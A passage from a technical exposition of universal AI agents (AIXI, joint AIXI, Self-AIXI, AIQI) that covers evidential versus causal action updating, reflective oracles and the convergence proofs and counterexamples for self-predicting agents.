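If missing percepts mean death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses action 1. If they mean ignorance, the agent assumes it will still receive at least 1, the lowest possible reward, in every cycle. The extra 1 it receives for as long as action 2 keeps returning percepts adds 1/3, so action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it.

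The table shows what happens when the same amount is subtracted from both rewards.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always 1 | Always 2, read as death | Always 2, read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

Under the death reading, the agent switches from action 1 to action 2 when the rewards fall, while under the ignorance reading it chooses action 2 throughout. The two readings agree in the middle row because the lowest reward there is 0, the same as the value of death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they always agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0. The usual range from 0 to 1 meets this condition, so ordinary AIXI behaves the same way under both.

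The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. If algorithms can approximate the agent's beliefs and a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, they can also approximate its worst-case value from below. The death reading's value generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative.

Neither advantage justifies expecting the worst when the agent doesn't know what will happen, and Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't either. They suggest looking for a principled way to give the missing probability to the percepts that the remaining programs predict, as Solomonoff's rescaling does. In their example, rescaling would make action 2 certain to return a percept every time. With rewards of 1 and 2, always choosing it would be worth 2, and the agent would ignore the risk.

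## Treating the agent's own actions as data to predict

AIXI's mixture ξ takes actions as inputs and doesn't predict them. Hutter considered many other definitions, and by 2003 he had ruled out all but one. In the remaining version, Solomonoff's predictor M reads actions and percepts as one long sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and predicts both. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the history and computes

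probability of percept e after action a = M(history, a, e) / M(history, a).

This version needs no separate mixture for agents. A program in M can also describe a world that contains the agent, while AIXI's programs describe only the world outside the agent. However, M treats the agent's choice as another observation, so choosing an action can change the agent's beliefs about things the action doesn't affect.

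### Actions as evidence and as interventions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the danger with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. A model describes an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box.

The model works well as a forecaster. When the expert opens the left box, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts that the expert will find it.

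Now suppose the system chooses a box itself by sampling from its forecast of what the expert would do, and the result is "left". If it treats this choice as evidence, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being on the left, because the expert would have opened the left box only if the prize were there. If the sample had been "right", it would have assigned probability 1 to the right box instead. The sample carries no information about where the prize is, so the system finds the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

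Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, written do(a). The two ways of updating differ by one factor (∝ means "is proportional to"):

as evidence: P(world | a, e) ∝ P(world) · P(a | world) · P(e | world, a)

as an intervention: P(world | do(a), e) ∝ P(world) · P(e | world, a)

The extra factor, P(a | world), is the probability that the expert would take action a in that world. It is informative when the expert acts, because the expert knows which world it is, but misleading when the system acts without that knowledge. A system that omits the factor still assigns probability 1/2 to the prize being in the left box after choosing that box, and it learns only from what it finds inside.

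AIXI already uses the second rule, since an action by itself doesn't change the weight of any program in ξ. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally avoids the delusion in this way, by using each action to select a probability distribution instead of treating it as a random event.

They also simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert in the model pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The system imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. When it treated its past actions as evidence, it favoured a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

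A short calculation shows why. A pull of arm 3 is six times as likely when arm 3 is the best arm as when arm 1 is, and a failure on arm 3 is a third as likely. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds in favour of arm 3 if the pull itself counts as evidence, but cuts them to a third if it is treated as an intervention. In one of the deluded runs, the system pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. Those results favour arm 3 over arm 1, the true best arm, by about 31 billion to 1 if the pulls count as evidence, but favour arm 1 by about 20,000 to 1 if they are treated as interventions.

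Self-delusion can arise in any predictor whose own outputs become part of its data, including this system, which imitates and doesn't plan. It can also arise in a planner. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog is worth −1, and taking a hint that reveals the right box reduces the reward by 0.1. If the planner treats its actions as evidence, opening either box seems to guarantee a value of 1, so it refuses the hint and earns 0 on average. If it treats them as interventions, opening a box without the hint has an expected value of 0, and taking the hint first has a value of 0.9.

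Ortega and colleagues stress that one cannot apply the second rule without knowing what causes what. Suppose an assistant waits to see which box someone opens and slips the prize into it. An observer would see the same actions and percepts with the same probabilities as before, but now opening the left box causes the prize to be there. A predictor such as M, which represents only these probabilities, can't distinguish the two cases. The division in Hutter's alternative always treats the action as evidence.

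### Evidential and causal choice over time

Philosophers have two theories of choice that correspond to these two rules. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Causal decision theory evaluates it by what it would bring about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the difference using a hidden state s that may influence both the agent's action and its percept:

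evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and an open box contains $1,000. The agent can take the closed box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in the closed box. If it assigns probability 1/2 to the million being there, it values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. The evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

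Evidential reasoning does worse in another example, where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. When handed a kitten, the evidential agent declines to pet it because petting would be evidence of infection. The causal agent pets the kitten, since doing so is pleasant and doesn't affect whether the agent is infected.

When the agent makes a series of choices, evidential decision theory splits into two versions. The action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence. The policy-evidential agent uses its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has only one version, because planned interventions provide no evidence. Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and compared their choices:

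| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb, with a contract on offer | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet it | Doesn't pet it | Pets it |
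| Kitten, with a doctor available | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet it | No doctor, doesn't pet it | Sees the doctor, pets it |

The contract costs $300,000 and adds a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs it if the prediction hasn't been made yet, because signing can still influence the prediction. The evidential agents avoid looking into the closed box even though looking is free. They would take both boxes once they knew what was inside, so looking would be evidence that the box is empty.

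The doctor can test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the plan as evidence, so it makes the appointment.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer, because causal agents end up with less money in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents do worse in the toxoplasmosis problem, where the agent decides whether to pet a kitten.

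All three agents treat past actions as evidence, even the causal one, which makes an exception only for the action it is about to take. This is reasonable in the parasite example, because the parasite influences whether someone pets a cat, so having petted one is evidence of infection. In the example with the prize and the frog, the prize's location doesn't influence a system that chooses at random, so the system's choices are not evidence of where the prize is. Whether an action is evidence of a hidden state thus depends on whether that state helped to cause it.

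### How actions shift the weights

Wyeth and Hutter analysed Hutter's alternative in 2025 and named the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans by expectimax, as AIXI does, but replaces ξ with a mixture ξᵁ derived from M by the division above. They describe ξᵁ as a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

The earlier two-cycle example, in which action L gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs, shows the difference. Suppose each program now also predicts the agent's actions, and only one cycle is left.

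| | 3-bit program | 5-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the choice | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability it gives to the agent choosing R | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reward for R | 0 | 1 |
| Weight AIXI uses to evaluate R | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weight joint AIXI uses to evaluate R | 0.31 | 0.69 |

AIXI values R at 0.2 and chooses L. Joint AIXI multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to R, so it values R at 0.69 and chooses R. If the 3-bit program is the true one, joint AIXI receives no reward.

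Habits can also shift Joint AIXI's weights. If an engineer makes both agents choose L five times, AIXI's odds for the 3-bit program stay at 4 to 1, because both programs predict the same reward for L. Joint AIXI's odds rise to about 236,000 to 1, because the 3-bit program predicted the choices better. The dogmatic prior kept AIXI from gathering evidence about other actions, but following that prior never made AIXI more confident in it.

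The shift disappears if every hypothesis combines a program for the agent with an unrelated program for the environment and is weighted by the product of their separate weights. The agent's part then cancels in the division, and Wyeth and Hutter show that the result equals AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. (The later design Self-AIXI assumes this kind of independence.) Joint AIXI therefore differs from AIXI because M also contains programs in which the agent's actions and its environment are linked.

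Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise mixture that keeps all the joint programs but updates each one's weight using only its predictions of percepts, so actions never change the weights. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every history at least as much probability as either ξ or ξᵁ does. The probability ξᵁ gives a history can fall arbitrarily far below the probability ξ gives it.

### Failing to learn a copying environment

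One of the simplest environments returns the agent's last action as its percept. A short program describes this rule, so AIXI's total logarithmic loss never exceeds that program's length, whatever actions the agent takes.

When every percept repeats the action before it, joint AIXI has the same kind of guarantee if a program can generate its actions, because one program can then print the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Without that condition the guarantee fails. Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability ξᵁ gives to the percepts so far tends to zero, so the total loss grows without bound.

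Rescaling M so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 partly repairs this. In any deterministic environment, the rescaled predictor's probability for the correct percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. The unscaled predictor therefore fails because some of its probability is missing, not because it expects the wrong bit. For example, if it gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, the missing 0.399 belongs to programs that stop producing output at this point. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.998.

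If we read missing probability as the chance of death, joint AIXI on such a sequence would keep predicting its own death, whereas AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero as long as it survives.

The repair gives no bound on how long learning takes. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences, since the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. In the copying environment, the percept is also the reward, so an agent that understood the rule would always output 1. That sequence is easy to predict, and joint AIXI would have no trouble learning from it.

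### Why the agent is missing from its own hypotheses

A universal predictor is reliable when one of its hypotheses matches the process that generates its data. In joint AIXI's case, this process includes joint AIXI, whose actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce. Theorists rank such problems by what an algorithm can achieve:

| Level | What an algorithm can do | Example |
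|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the answer and stop | The digits of π |
| Estimable | Come within any margin of error chosen in advance | The probabilities of a computable random process |
| Lower semicomputable | Approach the value from below, without showing how far it has to go | M(x), and the hypotheses in M |
| Limit-computable | Approach the value from either side, without showing how far it has to go | M's forecast of the next bit |
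| Δ⁰₃ | Do the same as a limit-computation, with help from a device that solves the halting problem | Possibly AIXI's exact choice of action |

Planning adds to the difficulty because computing the arg max requires identifying the better of two actions. If their values are equal, or agree to many decimal places, increasingly accurate approximations may keep changing which one looks better. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, but AIXI is defined to choose the best action.

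The predictor alone doesn't face this mismatch in a passive environment, where a separate computable rule generates the data. A similar mismatch arose when people reacted to M's forecasts, and it also underlies Bensinger's complaint that AIXI can't recognise an agent like itself. Adding AIXI to the class of hypotheses wouldn't obviously help, because an agent that planned with the larger class might be even harder to compute.

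### Agents that can predict agents like themselves

A reflective oracle can put the agent in the same class of machines as its hypotheses. Given a machine, its input and a threshold p, the oracle reports whether the machine's probability of printing a certain symbol is above or below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. This allows it to handle a machine that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts.

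An agent can find a probability by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to an interval of width 1/1,024. The agent never runs the other machine, so two agents can predict each other without simulating each other forever.

The oracle also assigns the probability that a machine runs forever to the outputs 0 and 1. If a machine prints 1 with probability 70%, prints 0 with probability 20% and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats the probability of a 1 as some fixed number between 70% and 80%, and the probability of a 0 as the rest.

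In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are machines that can consult the oracle, and the agent can choose its actions by consulting the same oracle, so it belongs to the class of things it can predict. If two actions tie for the highest value, the oracle may pick either one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. An ordinary computer can therefore approximate this agent ever more closely, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI.

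*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the construction to any number of players. It solves a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Each player should give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. This is hard because each player's best response to those beliefs must also be a strategy that the other players consider possible.

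In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player with a deterministic strategy loses as soon as the opponent learns to predict it, so both should choose at random. But an ordinary Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle can make these values exactly equal through the probability it assigns to replace the probability lost to machines that never halt.

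Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly provably end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the game, or even that it has other players, the result holds when they use Thompson sampling, since plain Bayesian agents may stop exploring too early. The class of environments used in the proof contains every estimable one, and with a suitable oracle all of them are limit-computable.

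The theory still places no limit on the players' computing time. All players must also consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to apply to real people.

### One model of agent and world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the oracle with joint prediction. Its hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The class includes every computable universe, with more weight on shorter descriptions. The oracle ensures that the class also contains the universe the agent is in, so the agent's forecasts of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities, which joint AIXI couldn't guarantee.

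Suppose the prize in the two-box example is hidden anew in each round. The earlier, overconfident model had no hypothesis in which whoever opens a box doesn't know where the prize is. If we add one and give it half the weight, the system expects the prize with probability 0.75 after choosing a box, which is still too high. The first time the box contains a frog, the hypothesis that the opener knows where the prize is gets ruled out, and the forecast is 0.5 from then on. The system still treats its actions as evidence, but under the remaining hypothesis they carry no information about where the prize is.

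An agent's own action can sometimes reveal what another agent will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. An evidential agent that assigns probability q to both copies making the same choice values cooperation at 3q and defection at 5 − 4q. It cooperates if q exceeds 5/7 (about 71%), so it cooperates with an exact copy, for which q is close to 1.

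The universal prior favours connections between an agent and its environment, such as a second agent that runs the same program. If the agent's program is 1,000 bits long, an independently drawn program would match it with probability about 2^(−1000). But an instruction to use the first program again might take only 20 bits, which gives a copy a chance of about one in a million. If the two agents then make the same binary choice 30 times in a row, the odds favour a copy over a partner who chooses at random by about 1,000 to 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. AIXI's mixture ignores this information because it does not raise a program's weight for predicting the agent's actions.

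The paper also proves that agents of this kind approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to those of the others. Approaching this equilibrium doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate. An agent that always defects never sees what happens when it cooperates, so its beliefs about cooperating can stay wrong, just as AIXI's beliefs can about actions it never tries.

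## Replacing lookahead with self-prediction

AIXI finds its future actions by maximising at every step up to its horizon. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) designed Self-AIXI, an agent that instead predicts its future actions from its record of past actions.

Catt and colleagues wanted, in part, to reduce wasted computation. A planner that searches from scratch after every percept discards the work it did for the previous one. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero avoid some of this waste by training a network to predict the moves their search picks, then using those predictions to guide later searches. This works well, but Catt and colleagues saw little theory to explain when it leads to optimal play.

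### Two mixtures and one maximisation

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ, which predicts percepts, and adds a second mixture, ζ, which averages over policies to predict the agent's own next action. After each action, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the policies that assigned that action higher probability. Because the two mixtures stay separate, the agent's actions never count as evidence about the environment, whereas in joint AIXI they do.

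For each possible action a, the agent calculates

Q(a) = the expected discounted reward if it takes a now and afterwards acts as ζ predicts, with ξ predicting the percepts.

The self-predicting agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. AIXI calculates Q-values the same way, except that it assumes its later actions will be the best ones instead of using predicted actions.

Suppose a maze has three doors in a row. At the first door, the agent can go home for a reward of 0.2 or go in. At each of the other two, it turns either left into a dead end with no reward or right. Two right turns earn a reward of 1. The agent knows the maze and counts only the reward of the current round.

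AIXI works backwards from the prize and values going in at 1. Self-AIXI values going in according to how it predicts it will act inside. If ζ gives left and right a probability of 1/2 each, going in is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is still better than going home. At the second door, turning right is worth 0.5 and turning left is worth 0. At the third, turning right is worth 1 and turning left is still worth 0. Self-AIXI therefore turns right both times and gets the prize.

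ζ now has a right turn on record at each door. If it estimates the chance of another as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n right turns in a row, going in is worth 0.44 after one round, 0.83 after nine and 0.98 after 98. The agent never maximises over more than one choice, but its estimate approaches the one AIXI gets by planning the whole route.

The single maximisation drives this improvement. By the agent's own estimate, the action with the highest Q is at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicts. ζ then learns from the better action, and the next comparison starts from a higher value. If the agent instead sampled its actions from ζ, it would only imitate its own past, and its chance of turning right would average one half forever.

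Exploration also comes to depend on self-prediction. In the two-cycle example with actions L and R, AIXI tries R once if it has seven or more cycles left, because it would keep choosing R if R paid 1. Suppose ζ gives a probability p to the agent's staying with R after such a success, and otherwise expects L. Over m cycles, starting with R is worth

0.2 + (m − 1)(0.6 + 0.08p),

compared with 0.6m for choosing L throughout. With p = 1, this is AIXI's calculation. With p = 1/2, the agent tries R only if it has at least 12 cycles left. With p = 0, it never does, because it expects to ignore whatever it finds out.

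### The convergence argument

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. They measure both agents by the value ξ assigns them on the histories Self-AIXI produces.

Catt and colleagues begin with the theorem that ξ's forecasts converge to the true environment, which also holds with policies and environments exchanged. ζ therefore learns to predict the agent's actions if its class of policies contains the agent's own policy. This condition is hard to meet because Self-AIXI, like AIXI, is uncomputable. They left the choice of class to later work, and reflective oracles now provide a class large enough to include the agent's policy.

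Once ζ predicts the agent's actions accurately, the agent can gain little by departing from the predicted behaviour for a single step. Call the largest such gain β. The proof has to show that the total shortfall is small too, where the shortfall is the best possible value minus the value of acting as ζ predicts. The shortfall now is at most β plus γ times the shortfall one cycle later, after whichever action makes it largest. If the later shortfall S were no larger than the present one, this would give S ≤ β + γS, and hence

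S ≤ β/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.001, the total shortfall would be at most 0.01.

The difficulty is that ζ learns only from the actions the agent takes, while "whichever action makes it largest" also covers the others. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning that the expected shortfall after the worst action is at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall on the agent's own path, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. The bound then becomes β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). For γ = 0.9, the shortfall off the path may be at most 11% larger, and for γ = 0.99 only 1% larger, so a more patient agent has to meet a stricter condition. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic classes of environments.

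Self-prediction can go wrong after a small change to the maze. If the reward for going home is 0.4 instead of 0.2, it exceeds the 0.25 that the agent expects from going in, so the agent goes home in every round. It would turn right at both inner doors if it reached them, but ζ gets no evidence of this and keeps assigning a probability of 1/2 to a right turn at each door.

Even with the assumption, the theorem shows only that Self-AIXI will match AIXI, which can stop exploring too early. Catt and colleagues chose this target because AIXI fails the stronger standards and agents that meet them tend to destroy themselves.

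### Tests against MC-AIXI-CTW

No computer can run either agent exactly, so Catt and colleagues compared approximations. They started from MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues presented in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). MC-AIXI-CTW replaces both parts of AIXI that a computer cannot handle.

Context tree weighting replaces Solomonoff's mixture. It mixes predictions of the next bit from rules that use at most a fixed number of preceding bits, such as 32 for a simple game or 96 for a small grid world, and the time for each update grows only in proportion to that limit. A theorem in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* shows why such a limited class can be enough even if it contains only a close approximation of the true environment. For any candidate in the class, the mixture's total error is at most −ln w + D, where w is the candidate's prior weight and D measures how far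 its forecasts diverge from the true ones.

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search. The search uses the model to simulate many possible futures, concentrates on actions that have done well so far, and averages the rewards. Each simulation starts inside a tree of situations for which the search keeps statistics. Once a simulation leaves the tree, the search picks actions uniformly at random until it reaches the horizon.

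Catt and colleagues changed only this last part. In their version, MC-Self-AIXI, a second context tree learns from the agent's past actions and chooses the simulated actions beyond the edge. Both agents ran 500 simulations per decision for 10,000 cycles. Both also took random actions early on, about 200 in total. The table gives the average reward per cycle over the last 2,000 cycles.

| Environment | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
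|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three environments, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. A likely reason for the improvement is that random simulated moves make a distant goal look worse than it is. An agent that has learned to walk to the goal square will not wander when it gets near, and the second context tree can reflect this.

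The evidence is thin, because each agent had only one run per environment. MC-AIXI can also reach optimal performance in these tasks with more data and computing time. Both agents searched a tree before every action, so the experiment shows that self-prediction can improve a search, but not whether it can replace one. Catt and colleagues hope that stronger sequence predictors, such as large language models, could serve as the self-model in practice. They add that the guarantees no longer hold if the self-model is a black box instead of a Bayesian mixture.

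### A self-model that is never put to the test

The conjecture about sensible behaviour off the path is false. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, indicated that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gave a rigorous proof. For any fixed number of steps that an agent searches ahead before relying on self-prediction, there are a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never learns to act as a far-sighted planner would.

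Suppose Self-AIXI, which maximises over one step, acts in an environment with two actions, up and down. Up gives a reward R as long as the agent has never chosen down, and nothing afterwards. Down gives 1 if the previous action was also down, and nothing otherwise. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and R be 0.85, and scale values so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. Choosing up forever is worth 0.85. Choosing down forever is worth 0.9, because only the first action goes unrewarded.

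The proof uses a machine on which ξ gives this environment nearly all the weight from the start, so AIXI chooses down and is ahead by the seventh cycle. On the same machine, ζ gives nearly all its weight to the policy "always up". A single down refutes that policy, so it makes no useful prediction about what follows one. The machine therefore also gives each remaining policy a twin that copies it until the first down and then chooses up forever. The twin's program is several bits shorter than the original's. If it were 10 bits shorter, the twin would have about 1,000 times the original's weight.

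Self-AIXI thus predicts that after one down it would return to up, which would then earn no reward. It values down at almost 0 and up at 0.85, so it chooses up in every cycle. Each up matches the self-model's prediction, so the self-model never loses weight.

Self-AIXI's prediction about what follows a down is wrong. After one down, a second would give an immediate reward of 1 and up would give none, so Self-AIXI would choose down again. But it never chooses the first down, so it never discovers the error. On its own path, the shortfall of the predicted behaviour is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. Just after a down, the shortfall is almost 1, about 20 times as large, but the proof of convergence allows an increase of only 11%.

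Searching deeper does not help if the depth is fixed, and the loss can grow. Against an agent that searches k steps ahead, the environment rewards down only after k unrewarded downs in a row, and R lies between γ^(k+1) and γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, R could be 0.33. The agent takes this reward in every cycle, while AIXI receives nothing for ten cycles and then 1 in every cycle after that. The problem disappears if the search depth grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero.

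Like the dogmatic prior, this counterexample depends on a machine chosen to cause trouble and on a belief the agent never tests. Here, however, the environment model is nearly perfect, and the untested belief is about the agent itself. AIXI does not have this fault because it calculates its later choices instead of predicting them.

### Repairing Self-AIXI with random actions

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repeat Wyeth's objection that the original proof rests on unjustified assumptions, and repair the proof by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI picks a random action with a small fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q, as before.

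The random actions make every detour part of the history from which the self-model learns. Suppose τ is 2% and there are two actions. The agent then takes each action with a probability of at least 1%, and any series of three actions with a probability of at least one in a million. A large error after such a detour would now raise the self-model's overall error. If the overall error falls below a billionth, the average error after a three-step detour is at most two thousandths. Since the overall error tends to zero, so does the error after every detour of a given length. Discounting makes very long detours irrelevant, so the proof no longer needs the assumption about behaviour off the path.

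In the environment with up and down, a single random down is enough to make Self-AIXI keep choosing down, because it finds that a second down now gives a reward of 1.

The repaired agent has a stronger guarantee than the one Catt and colleagues wanted. In every environment in its class, the gap between the best value still available and the value of its own policy eventually stays below a chosen ε, with probability 1. AIXI has no such guarantee. The agent still needs a class of policies that contains its own. It also never becomes exactly optimal, because it keeps taking random detours. A smaller ε requires a smaller τ, which makes the detours rarer and the self-model slower to learn about them.

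Random actions also take no account of danger, so the agent will eventually enter any trap that it keeps getting the chance to enter.

### Predicting reward without predicting the world

Self-AIXI still needs ξ to predict the consequences of its actions. Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), has no model of the environment. It applies universal induction to returns, where a return is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next H cycles. Each hypothesis takes the history and a possible action and assigns a probability to each possible return, without predicting what the agent will observe.

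AIQI averages the hypotheses' forecasts, calculates each action's expected return and chooses the action with the highest expected return. Like the repaired Self-AIXI, it sometimes acts at random. It rounds each return down to one of M levels to keep the number of possible returns finite.

The agent can't learn from a return until it has received all the rewards in it. If H is 3, the return for cycle 10 includes the rewards of cycles 10, 11 and 12, so the agent can't use it as data until cycle 13. AIQI therefore divides the cycles among N predictors, with N at least as large as H. If N is also 3, one predictor handles cycles 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and at each of these cycles the returns for its earlier cycles are complete.

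Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, too, eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best available value. The discount factor and ε determine the settings that the proof requires. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, they are:

| Setting | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Probability of a random action | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Levels of return, M | At least 1,000 |
| Length of a return, H | 66 cycles |
| Number of predictors, N | At least 104 |

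N is larger than H here because the proof must track the agent's forecasts through hypothetical detours, and the extra predictors keep the necessary returns available.

The main condition is that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of the returns. This is again self-referential, because those probabilities depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its forecasts. A reflective oracle can again provide a suitable class. AIXI needs only the environment to be in its class, because it maximises over its own later actions instead of predicting them.

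The guarantee also covers only histories that AIQI itself produces. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of another agent playing rounds of five cycles. Choosing A all five times earns 1, starting with A but failing to finish the series earns 0, and starting with B earns 0.3. The other agent completes the series in only 15% of the rounds it starts with A. AIQI therefore learns that starting with A is worth 0.15 on average and starting with B is worth 0.3, so it recommends B. That is correct for an agent that will play the rest of the round as badly as the other agent does, but a planner that knew the rules would choose A five times and earn 1.

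AIXI does well in such cases whenever any policy can, because it can combine what it has learned about single steps into an untried plan. AIQI stores only the total reward that followed each action, and that total is affected by the later mistakes of whoever was acting.

Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI did better in all three for the same computing time, over eight runs each. It decides much faster because it simulates no futures, so it completed 100,000 cycles while MC-AIXI-CTW completed 10,000. The comparison therefore favours the agent that needs less computing per decision. MC-AIXI-CTW ran only 40 simulations per decision in the grid, and it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computing.

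### What is left of the planning layer

These designs divide the work between prediction and choice differently:

| Agent | What it predicts | Choices it maximises over | What its hypotheses must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | All of them up to the horizon | The environment |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | The next one | The environment and its own policy |
| AIQI | Its own returns | The next one | The returns its own policy produces |

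An agent can therefore be far-sighted without deep search. In the maze, an agent that maximised over one choice at a time came to value a prize three doors away, because its predictor had learned how the agent would behave at the later doors. An agent can also be far-sighted without a full model of the environment, as AIQI is. Under the conditions of the proofs, both AIQI and the repaired Self-AIXI end up close to optimal.

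Each agent still receives a reward and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Without that choice, Self-AIXI would only predict percepts and its own actions, and AIQI would only predict returns.

The designs also differ in how much their predictors depend on the goal. If someone changes how AIXI scores its percepts, ξ stays valid and AIXI can plan for the new goal at once. Self-AIXI can also keep ξ, but ζ would keep predicting the choices the agent made under the old goal until new actions corrected it. AIQI would have to recalculate every return in its record, and the recalculated returns would still reflect actions chosen under the old goal.
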